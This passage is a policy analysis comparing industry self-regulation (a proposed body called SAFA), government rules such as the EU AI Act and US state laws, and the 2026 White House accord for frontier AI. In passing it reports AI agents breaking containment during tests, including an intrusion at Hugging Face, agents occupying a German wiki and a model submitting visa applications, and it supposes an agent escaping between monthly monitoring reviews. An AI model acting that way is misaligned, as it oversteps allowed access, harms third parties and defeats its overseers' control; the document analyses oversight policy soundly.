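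Hassabis suggests that being designated a frontier lab would carry prestige. His plan also includes a stronger incentive to take part, because passing the tests would eventually become a legal condition for deploying any frontier model in the United States. SAFA, as reported, has no equivalent requirement, and the working group expected to begin without Meta.

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to get labs to pause together when a model fails its tests. The labs could respond to public pressure, sign an agreement, share a single auditor or obey a law. Public pressure and laws can both affect a lab that refuses to join, but only a law can set a definite penalty for refusing.

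#### When the labs meet again

Real labs face this choice with every new model, which improves the prospects for a voluntary body. Suppose that each lab tests fully until its rival releases a model without testing, and then stops testing for good. The first lab to skip testing gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Continuing to test is therefore worthwhile if the lab gives each round more than a third of the weight it gives the one before.

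The threat of retaliation works only if each lab can see whether the other really tested its model. SAFA could help even without fines, since certified auditors could tell each lab what its rivals were doing. According to Lawfare, at least one leading company has said it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner." The threat would still fail if a lab expected to get so far ahead that its rivals' later choices no longer mattered, and recursive self-improvement makes that a serious possibility.

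Labs do sometimes act cautiously alone, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to improve safety and security, and that the pause set it back against competitors. The real payoffs may also be less harsh than those in the game, because a dangerous release can hurt the company responsible. But the Future of Life Institute found that four leading labs had weakened or dropped their promises to pause alone, which suggests that the competitive pressure is real. This is a strong argument for a common rule with a penalty for breaking it, although a government could also provide one.

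### The labs know their models best

Hassabis wants the labs to help write the first tests, which makes sense because the people who build a model know which tools bring out its abilities and which tests have become too easy for it. Their companies also have the computing power and money for large-scale testing.

However, a lab can know a model well and still judge it too leniently, as Anthropic did in its first account of its security incidents. The AI labs also lack some of the knowledge that testing requires. For tests related to national security, Hassabis would bring in federal agencies and the US National Labs, presumably because they know things about weapons that private companies do not.

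Another risk is that a company that helps write a test will train its model to do well on it, so the model could score well without being any safer. To prevent this, Hassabis wants the body to build its own expertise and eventually write tests that the labs have not seen. His plan therefore depends on the labs' expertise mainly in the early stages. This early dependence is a good reason to consult the labs and ask them to pay, but a weaker reason to let them run the body.

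### A private body can change its tests quickly

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei noted that AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies.

If Congress wrote specific tests into a law, they could be out of date before the law took effect. Hassabis suggests that a standards body revise its tests about every three months and replace any on which models score too well for the results to distinguish between them.

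The comparison with a legislature is a little unfair, because Congress could give an agency the power to require testing and let the agency's staff keep the tests current. Amodei thought politics was too slow but still wanted an agency that could block releases.

Industry bodies can also be slow, because competitors have to agree on the rules. SAFA's working group had been meeting since July but had apparently published no rules by early December. A body that can tighten its tests every three months could relax them just as often, so its charter would need to make relaxing them difficult. Speed is a convincing reason to prefer an industry body to detailed rules in a statute, but a much less convincing reason to prefer one to a well-funded agency.

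### Something is needed while the government hesitates

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write for the Council on Foreign Relations that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the White House's FINRA-style plan. That plan had stalled by late August. Supporters of an industry-run body could reasonably say that the realistic choice that autumn was between common rules written by the industry and none.

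Amodei's timetable makes this argument more urgent. Six to 12 months from his September essay is March to September 2027. If SAFA started in January, it could have incident reporting in place before then, while a new federal agency probably could not.

In the meantime, the government was testing models through CAISI, and the White House had a voluntary framework and, from September 29, an accord with technology executives. A temporary industry body could also weaken the case for a permanent law, because legislators might decide that the companies had already solved the problem.

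Supporters can reply that the three companies also want a law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, and Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Hassabis's proposal explicitly makes the voluntary stage a step toward a mandatory one. It is therefore hard to accuse the three of wanting permanent self-regulation. SAFA would be more convincing as a temporary measure if its charter set an expiry date or committed it to handing over its tests to a federal body, but no report mentions either.

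### Replies on conflicts of interest

The obvious objection is that the companies would be writing their own rules. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry can restrain itself.

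Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve a company's interests. He replies that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's motives, so the supporters' practical safeguards matter more than his assurance.

One safeguard is to embed outside evaluators in a company. Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. The right to publish is especially valuable because it would make a bad result harder to hide. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank regulators are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic's evaluators could warn the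 public but could not force the company to act.

Another safeguard is independent board members. Hassabis wants some but does not say how many or who should appoint them. One independent member on a board of nine would be of little use, but a majority chosen by someone other than the labs would answer much of the objection.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposed requiring each frontier developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set the standards for evaluators together. SAFA would apparently certify auditors without a government partner, which would give the labs more control over who checks their work.

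Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in established companies and should support developers of both open and closed models. SAFA would be better able to meet that test if open-weight developers helped write its first rules instead of becoming subject to them later.

Supporters can also argue that the labs have a selfish reason to want strict rules, because a disaster at one company would damage them all. Amodei urges every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This shared interest is probably strong enough to produce good rules for reporting incidents and sealing off tests, which burden each lab fairly little. It is much less reliable when a lab has to hold back a profitable model that its competitors are about to match.

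## The case for rules made and enforced by governments

Nothing in the reported plan for SAFA would force a lab to hold back a profitable model. Some critics of self-regulation think only public law can do that. Several prominent ones called for binding rules in late September 2026, the week the press reported the plan.

### Who asked for binding rules

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC's *Meet the Press* that politicians and law enforcement had to help decide on AI safeguards and monitoring, and that this "has to be a required thing." He wanted Congress to pass a law, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). He also said that AI was powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths, according to Constantin's *Bill Gates warns AI could cause a billion deaths* (2026). His remark that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough"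 goes too far, because two days after the interview aired, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with technology executives that lets their companies police themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

A person can want binding rules for AI companies without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, said on September 24 that AI companies could not go on "marking your own homework" for another 10 or 20 years. He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, but did not think they had to include testing before release, according to Constantin's *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (2026). A month later he dismissed tech leaders' direst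 warnings as "apocalyptic hyperbole," according to Lester's *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick Clegg* (2026).

Governments made the most formal appeal. When the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on September 21, leaders or ministers of 20 countries had signed it, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The signatories asked for:

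- companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks
- governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds

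The statement is more cautious than it first appears. The signatories addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies and did not say which law would make it mandatory. They listed no power to punish among the new institution's tasks. They also welcomed "recently launched initiatives" on frontier risks, a phrase broad enough to include the three companies' own plans. The statement is good evidence that many governments want public oversight, but not that they oppose an industry body.

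The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by September 22. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so the signatories can influence them mainly by setting conditions for selling in the signatories' own markets. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use the UK's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). France published a separate declaration in November.

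### What a private body lacks

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister and the first name on the statement, had explained his reasoning to the news agency NTB the week before. He said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect, because states are the main buyers of weapons and already license their export. But it is a fair challenge to anyone who takes the labs' warnings seriously and still wants the labs in charge of the response.

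The first weakness of a private body is that companies would write rules for themselves. SAFA's founders might, for example, have to decide what score on a hacking test should trigger stronger safeguards. Each company has a rough idea of how its next model will score, and a threshold just above that score would let it avoid adding those safeguards. The threshold could end up too high even if everyone acts in good faith, because experts disagree about where it belongs and a company with a model to sell is likely to find the arguments for a higher one more persuasive. A public agency can consider the same arguments without having a model to sell, although the companies will lobby it too.

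A private body also has no legal power to obtain documents from an unwilling company. If an auditor asked for the logs of a suspicious test and the lab refused, citing trade secrets, SAFA could withdraw a certificate or perhaps sue under its membership contract. A regulator could fine the lab for refusing or for handing over misleading records. Critics sometimes underrate contracts, though. Members could agree in advance to open their records and to delay a release after a bad audit, and a court might enforce that agreement.

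But members can leave, and they are most likely to do so when a rule starts to cost them money. SAFA could make this less likely by requiring a year's notice, which would probably keep a lab in the body through at least one major release. The labs would have to accept that condition when they joined, before they knew what it would cost.

The last argument is about democracy. In March, a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of government wrote in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) that "a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens." Voters can remove legislators who pass a bad law, and courts can overrule a regulator that exceeds its powers. People who dislike a SAFA rule would have no comparable remedy. Clegg worries that AI's need for so much capital concentrates power in a small number of people. A private body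 run by the three leading companies would add rule-making to the power they already have.

A US law would only partly solve this, because people in Kenya or Pakistan cannot vote for Congress either. At the UN in September, Türkiye's president called for an international convention on AI, and Pakistan supported pacing frontier development but warned that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping," according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026).

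### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union already has many of the powers that SAFA would lack. Its AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025 these providers have had to test their models by trying to make them fail or misbehave, assess the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and 15 for reporting serious harm.

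Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and access to a model, evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict its availability. These powers apply to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Meta could therefore stay out of SAFA, but it could avoid the Act only by giving up the European market for its models. But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so a dangerous model could be in use before officials examined it.

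The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These two companies are invented:

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount is larger, and the smaller company in the table could lose 7.5% of its turnover.

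The largest possible fine, €1.2 billion, is about 11 days of revenue for the larger company. If an early release raised one month's revenue by more than about 36%, the increase would more than cover the fine. The power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent for a company of this size, because a restriction takes away the sales that made breaking the rules worthwhile.

#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

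The Commission was slow to use these powers. According to Constantin, nobody had reported an enforcement action against a model provider in the first seven weeks, although OpenAI had filed an incident report about its own agents occupying a German wiki.

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It did not appear to have opened them by December 5.

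Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But the Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The exemption may protect a prototype better than a model that was already on sale when its developer tested it. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers would not cover the type of accident that started the debate unless legislators changed the law.

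### Amodei's outline for a US law

Amodei, whose company is one of SAFA's three planned founders, also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a US law for frontier labs that would include:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the labs
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one

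SAFA could provide a version of the first three for its members. Only a government could block a training run against a company's will. The labs could agree on a waiting period among themselves, but any pact to slow development carries antitrust risk.

If a lab finished training a much stronger model on March 1, 2027, it could start using the model to develop its successor on April 30 under a 60-day wait, or on May 30 under a 90-day wait. The delay applies to work inside the lab, which most proposals for testing before release ignore. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the development Amodei fears most, and would give people time to study each model before it is used to develop the next.

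The wait alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during an evaluation, because a lab would spend the 60 to 90 days running evaluations. Such a law would need rules for sealing off test environments. It would also need to define "much stronger," or a lab could avoid the wait by describing each new model as a small improvement.

Critics can fairly say that a law designed by the head of a leading lab has the same conflict of interest as a standard written by the lab. Small companies would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for risk assessments and outside tests. But the waiting period would often apply first to whichever lab was ahead and give its competitors time to catch up, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole plan as self-serving.

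Amodei does not support a general pause. At the UN Security Council in September, he went beyond domestic law and proposed both narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

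Anthropic is helping to plan SAFA, but its chief executive is also asking for a law, so the disagreement is mostly about what should happen until one passes.

### Congress and the states

No bill before Congress in early December 2026 seemed close to creating the system Amodei described. The closest was probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting models down in an emergency, and the House bill on CAISI would give the government's tester a legal basis.

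Each of the three bills will lapse unless it passes before the Congress considering it ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, at about the time the three companies hope to launch SAFA.

Some states have already acted. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious risks. But its definition of an incident is narrow and mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it is doubtful that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would count.

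New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Neither state requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. These laws can make companies disclose more, and a state lawsuit would embarrass them, but the fines alone are unlikely to change a decision about a release.

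### Delay, expertise and conflicting laws

Defenders of an industry body reply that governments are slow, and the EU's record supports them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine model providers more than five years later. Clegg, who worked for the Commission and later sat in the European Parliament, calls the Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers added rules for generative AI to a bill they had designed for something else. He also thinks it could put European AI companies at a serious disadvantage.

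Much of the delay came from negotiating one very broad law. A short statute on frontier models could pass faster if legislators agreed on it. US legislators have not agreed, and the White House's draft order for a new regulator stalled in August.

Governments are also short of testers, which already worried some members of SAFA's working group. A law that required every frontier model to pass a government test would create a queue if there were too few testers. Congress could pay for more staff or charge the labs a fee, but skilled evaluators are scarce and AI companies can usually offer them more money. A regulator would probably have to rely on private testers for some years, which is a good reason for it to set their qualifications and choose them itself.

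Governments also have interests of their own. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Claude Fable 5, though developers had no public standard they could follow to avoid such an order. CAISI's staff were later asked to report informally to the White House. An agency with the power to block training could use it to protect the public, but it could also favor a company with friends in the administration. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit that danger. A statute can require all three, which is a reason to pass one instead of leaving officials to improvise.

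National rules can also conflict. From January 2027 a lab that suffers a serious incident might have to notify New York within 72 hours, the EU within five or 15 days and California within 15 days, under different definitions of a serious incident. President Trump objected to such a patchwork in December 2025 and issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order cannot repeal them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called at the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. In November Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed policymakers, researchers and developers to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

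SAFA could be useful even to people who distrust it if it produced a single incident form that satisfied all three jurisdictions. This would save companies work and make reports easier to compare. Governments could accept the form and still punish a lab that failed to submit it.

### Writing a private standard into law

Supporters of SAFA can also argue that its standards would be a first draft of government standards. Legislators could wait to see which tests worked and then require them, drawing on experience that governments don't yet have.

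The EU's code of practice is a partial precedent. The AI Act states the duties in general terms, and the code explains how a provider can meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, but Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. A company that declined to join SAFA would have no such duty.

But the EU passed its law first, and independent experts then led the drafting of the code, with companies among many participants. The code therefore shows that a government can leave technical detail to a document that is easier to revise than a statute, but not that a standard written by three companies will later become law, or that it will be strict enough if it does.

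If a US law required labs to follow whatever standards SAFA currently published, the companies could weaken their legal duties by editing those standards. US agencies normally avoid this by adopting a specific edition of a private standard, so that later changes have no legal effect until the agency approves them. But if the tests need revising about every three months, as Hassabis thinks, the agency would need enough experts to judge each revision, or it would soon be enforcing tests no longer suited to the latest models.

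## The case for leaving each company to police itself

Supporters of SAFA and of a government regulator agree that someone outside a lab should set its safety rules. But several influential people in American business and politics think each company can set its own, perhaps with an outside auditor to check that it follows them. The White House took roughly this position in the autumn of 2026, when it signed an accord with six companies that leaves each to design its own controls.

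### Who objected to outside rules, and why

Li reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the regulator that the Trump administration considered over the summer, and that both had questioned new AI rules more generally. Li quotes neither man, and neither appears to have commented on SAFA itself.

Huang had said that predictions of an AI catastrophe had no basis in science, and anyone who agrees will see little for a regulator to prevent. Zuckerberg told reporters on September 29 that the accord was meant to give people "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend," according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). He called it "a start." So he accepts common principles and outside audits, even though he opposed the proposed regulator.

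Both men have commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train models, and a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Meta was not part of the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and could have ended up following rules its competitors wrote, which is a reasonable complaint whatever Meta's motives are.

President Trump's main concern is competition with China. In May he canceled an event with technology executives because he disliked a draft of his executive order on AI, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, 2026). The version he signed in June expressly avoids authorizing mandatory licensing of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. But that same month, his Commerce Department forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

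David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objects to regulation more broadly. Shortly before the June order, he wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America," according to Trends MENA. In December, Axios reported that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." He was attacking a proposed law, so the remark doesn't show what he thinks of SAFA. But the same suspicion could apply to SAFA, because its founders would write rules that smaller competitors might struggle to meet.

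#### Do companies have enough reason to be careful?

Trump offered a more positive argument when he announced the accord, saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A lab that causes a disaster could lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits, so it has a reason to be careful even without a regulator. OpenAI provided some evidence for this the day before the accord, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

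The trouble with self-policing is that a company bears only part of the damage it causes. Suppose a $100 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points. It would prevent $200 million of damage on average, so it is worth buying. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, it would save only $40 million on average, and would be $60 million better off without the precaution.

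Stricter liability law could make a company pay for more of the harm it causes. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the AP that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability works least well for the largest disasters.

#### Is it safer for labs to do things differently?

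Another argument for separate rules is that they confine the effects of a mistake to one lab, while a mistake in a common standard affects everyone. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since Anthropic, Google and Meta all had problems during tests involving the same outside company, Irregular.

But labs that work separately can repeat one another's mistakes. If Google had promptly told its competitors about its incident in May, they might have checked their own test environments sooner. Labs could share such warnings without adopting a common standard, so the incidents are a better argument for incident reporting than for identical controls.

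Separate rules also have a legal advantage, because they avoid the doubts that antitrust officials have raised about agreements between rivals.

### The White House accord of September 29

The accord is a one-page document that Trump posted on his platform, Truth Social, after a lunch with technology executives. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

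Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which helped found the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did Amazon.

The signatories begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is then supposed to take four steps:

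1. Set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
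3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. Name an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee this work and receive reports from the control teams and the internal and external auditors.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the companies were already doing part of what the accord covers. But the accord also applies during training and makes no exception for prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

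The weakest part is the phrase "as intended," because the auditor checks whether a company's controls work the way the company designed them, not whether they are good enough. For example, a lab might decide to review its agents' internet activity once a month. If staff do so, the control is working as intended and the lab could pass its audit. But an agent that escaped the day after a review would have about four weeks before anyone looked. A common standard could require constant monitoring, and an auditor could then fail the lab for checking too rarely.

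#### Legal force

Trump called the accord "morally binding." House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced it with him, described it as a statement of principles and of "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry." The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law eventually.

The accord has no penalties, but breaking it might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company never intended to keep might count as deception. Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore serious warnings, although they rarely win. Both routes would be slow and uncertain, and regulators and shareholders would mostly act after something had gone wrong.

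Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Just after signing the document, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

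#### The oversight committee

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a board of about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise." On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which seems to have replaced that board. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

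The task force's main assignment was to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Some of its members run agencies that can investigate companies, but no account of the task force itself describes a power to fine a company or delay a model.

Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is no evidence that the donation influenced the accord, but it makes the White House harder to present as a neutral judge of whether OpenAI has kept its word.

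### How the accord compares with SAFA

Unlike the accord, which is a signed document, SAFA is a reported plan, so some of the differences below could disappear once SAFA publishes its rules.

| | White House accord | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Each company designs its own controls | SAFA writes common rules |
| Who audits | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company hires | Auditors certified by SAFA; who chooses and pays them is undecided |
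| Who sees the results | A committee of the company's own board | Undecided |
| Who is covered | The six signatories, including Meta | Membership is undecided; the first round is not expected to include Meta or many open-weight developers |
| What follows a breach | No penalty in the accord | No penalty reported |

The accord's clearest advantage is that Meta signed it. A modest commitment that covers Meta and xAI may reduce risk more than a stricter rule that covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, especially since Meta had one of the security incidents.

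The accord's clearest disadvantage is secrecy, because audit reports go only to a company's directors. A board could receive a damning report, disagree with it and release the model anyway, and the public might never find out. Zuckerberg said the accord was supposed to give the public confidence, but secret reports are unlikely to reassure the 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken less than two weeks earlier, who worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

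The text of the accord is at least public, whereas a group of advocates had to ask the White House in early September to release its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The four steps give no company a way to check another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other." Google would not see Meta's audit, and each would have to guess how careful the other was. This leaves the competitive problem from the earlier two-lab game mostly unsolved, because a lab will hesitate to delay a release if it cannot tell whether its rivals are delaying theirs.

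The accord and SAFA could also work together. The signatories need outside auditors, and SAFA would certify auditors. If the six companies agreed to hire only certified auditors and to use SAFA's rules as the minimum for their internal controls, the accord would gain the common standard it lacks, and that standard would cover companies outside SAFA. No report describes such a plan, and Meta might refuse to use a standard that its competitors had written.

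### What the companies and the government had done by December

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord.

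Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and another of the vice chairs, is to build a system through which labs report breaches, hacks and other problems to the government. The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Its leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The warning shows that officials wanted more than the accord requires, since none of the accord's four steps mentions telling the government about an incident. It is less clear what they would do to a company that ignored them.

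The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on December 3, nine weeks after the signing. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the task force and the companies agreed on.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
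- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls

By January 31, 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying

The White House statement's wording about the board is softer than the rest. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

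The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. The auditor has no deadline to finish, so the board committee could meet in January and review compliance without an audit report. Audits are therefore unlikely to reveal much about the companies' controls before February, and the public may not see them even then.

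By the first week of December, the government had set up its task force and the companies had agreed to a timetable. None of the six appears to have announced an auditor hired under the accord. The deadline had not passed, so it would be unfair to call this a failure, but nobody can yet cite the accord as evidence that self-policing works.

### Do common standards shut out smaller rivals?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends largely on the cost of complying. Many of the costs of testing a model depend on the model and the tests, not the developer's revenue. A thorough search for hacking ability takes about as many experts and computers at a small company as at a large one.

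Suppose that a standard requires $10 million of testing a year. The figure is only an illustration.

| Annual revenue | Testing bill | Share of revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million | 0.05% | about 4 hours |
| $50 million | $10 million | 20% | 73 days |

The burden is 400 times heavier for the small firm. If the small firm had been making a profit of 10% of revenue, or $5 million, the cost would turn that into a loss of $5 million. The cost would barely affect the large firm, which could even gain from the rule, intentionally or not, if it drove a competitor out of the market.

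The effect depends on who pays, however. If the two firms shared the combined bill of $20 million in proportion to their revenue, the small firm would pay about $50,000 and the large one about $19.95 million, roughly 0.1% of revenue for each. A standards body that charged fees this way could remove most of the financial disadvantage, although the small firm would still spend staff time on the tests and might have to wait for the results.

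#### Exempting weaker models

Supporters of common standards also reply that most small firms would never have to pay these costs, because rules like those Hassabis proposed would cover only models above a capability threshold. A company with $50 million in revenue usually cannot afford to train one of the world's most capable models, so the second row of the table would describe few real companies at first.

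That could change as training gets cheaper. If a model at the threshold costs $400 million to train today and the cost halves every year, it would cost $50 million after three years and $12.5 million after five. Many more firms could then cross a threshold that once applied only to the largest companies.

SAFA could keep raising the threshold so that it covered only the leading models. This would protect small firms, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because better models exist. For dangerous abilities like this, it would make more sense to keep the threshold fixed and help small developers pay for the tests.

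#### Meta and open-weight developers

According to Li, Meta and many open-weight developers were expected to fall outside the first round of SAFA's evaluations. This weakens the charge of capture, at least to begin with. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main companies that must pay for the first tests, they are mostly raising their own costs.

The charge is more convincing for later rounds, when other developers might have to meet rules that the founders wrote to suit their own existing practices.

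For open-weight developers, what a rule requires may matter more than the cost of complying. OpenAI can watch how people use a model on its own servers and block dangerous requests. An open-weight developer cannot do this once people have downloaded its model, and users can remove the safeguards by retraining it. If SAFA required every frontier lab to monitor its users, an open-weight developer could not comply however much it spent, so the rule would in effect ban releasing the weights of models above the threshold.

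There might be a good safety argument for such a ban, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. But three companies that compete with open-weight models should not decide whether to impose one. SAFA could avoid the problem by stating the result it wants, such as a low chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, and letting developers choose how to achieve it. An open-weight developer might, for instance, remove the dangerous material from its training data.

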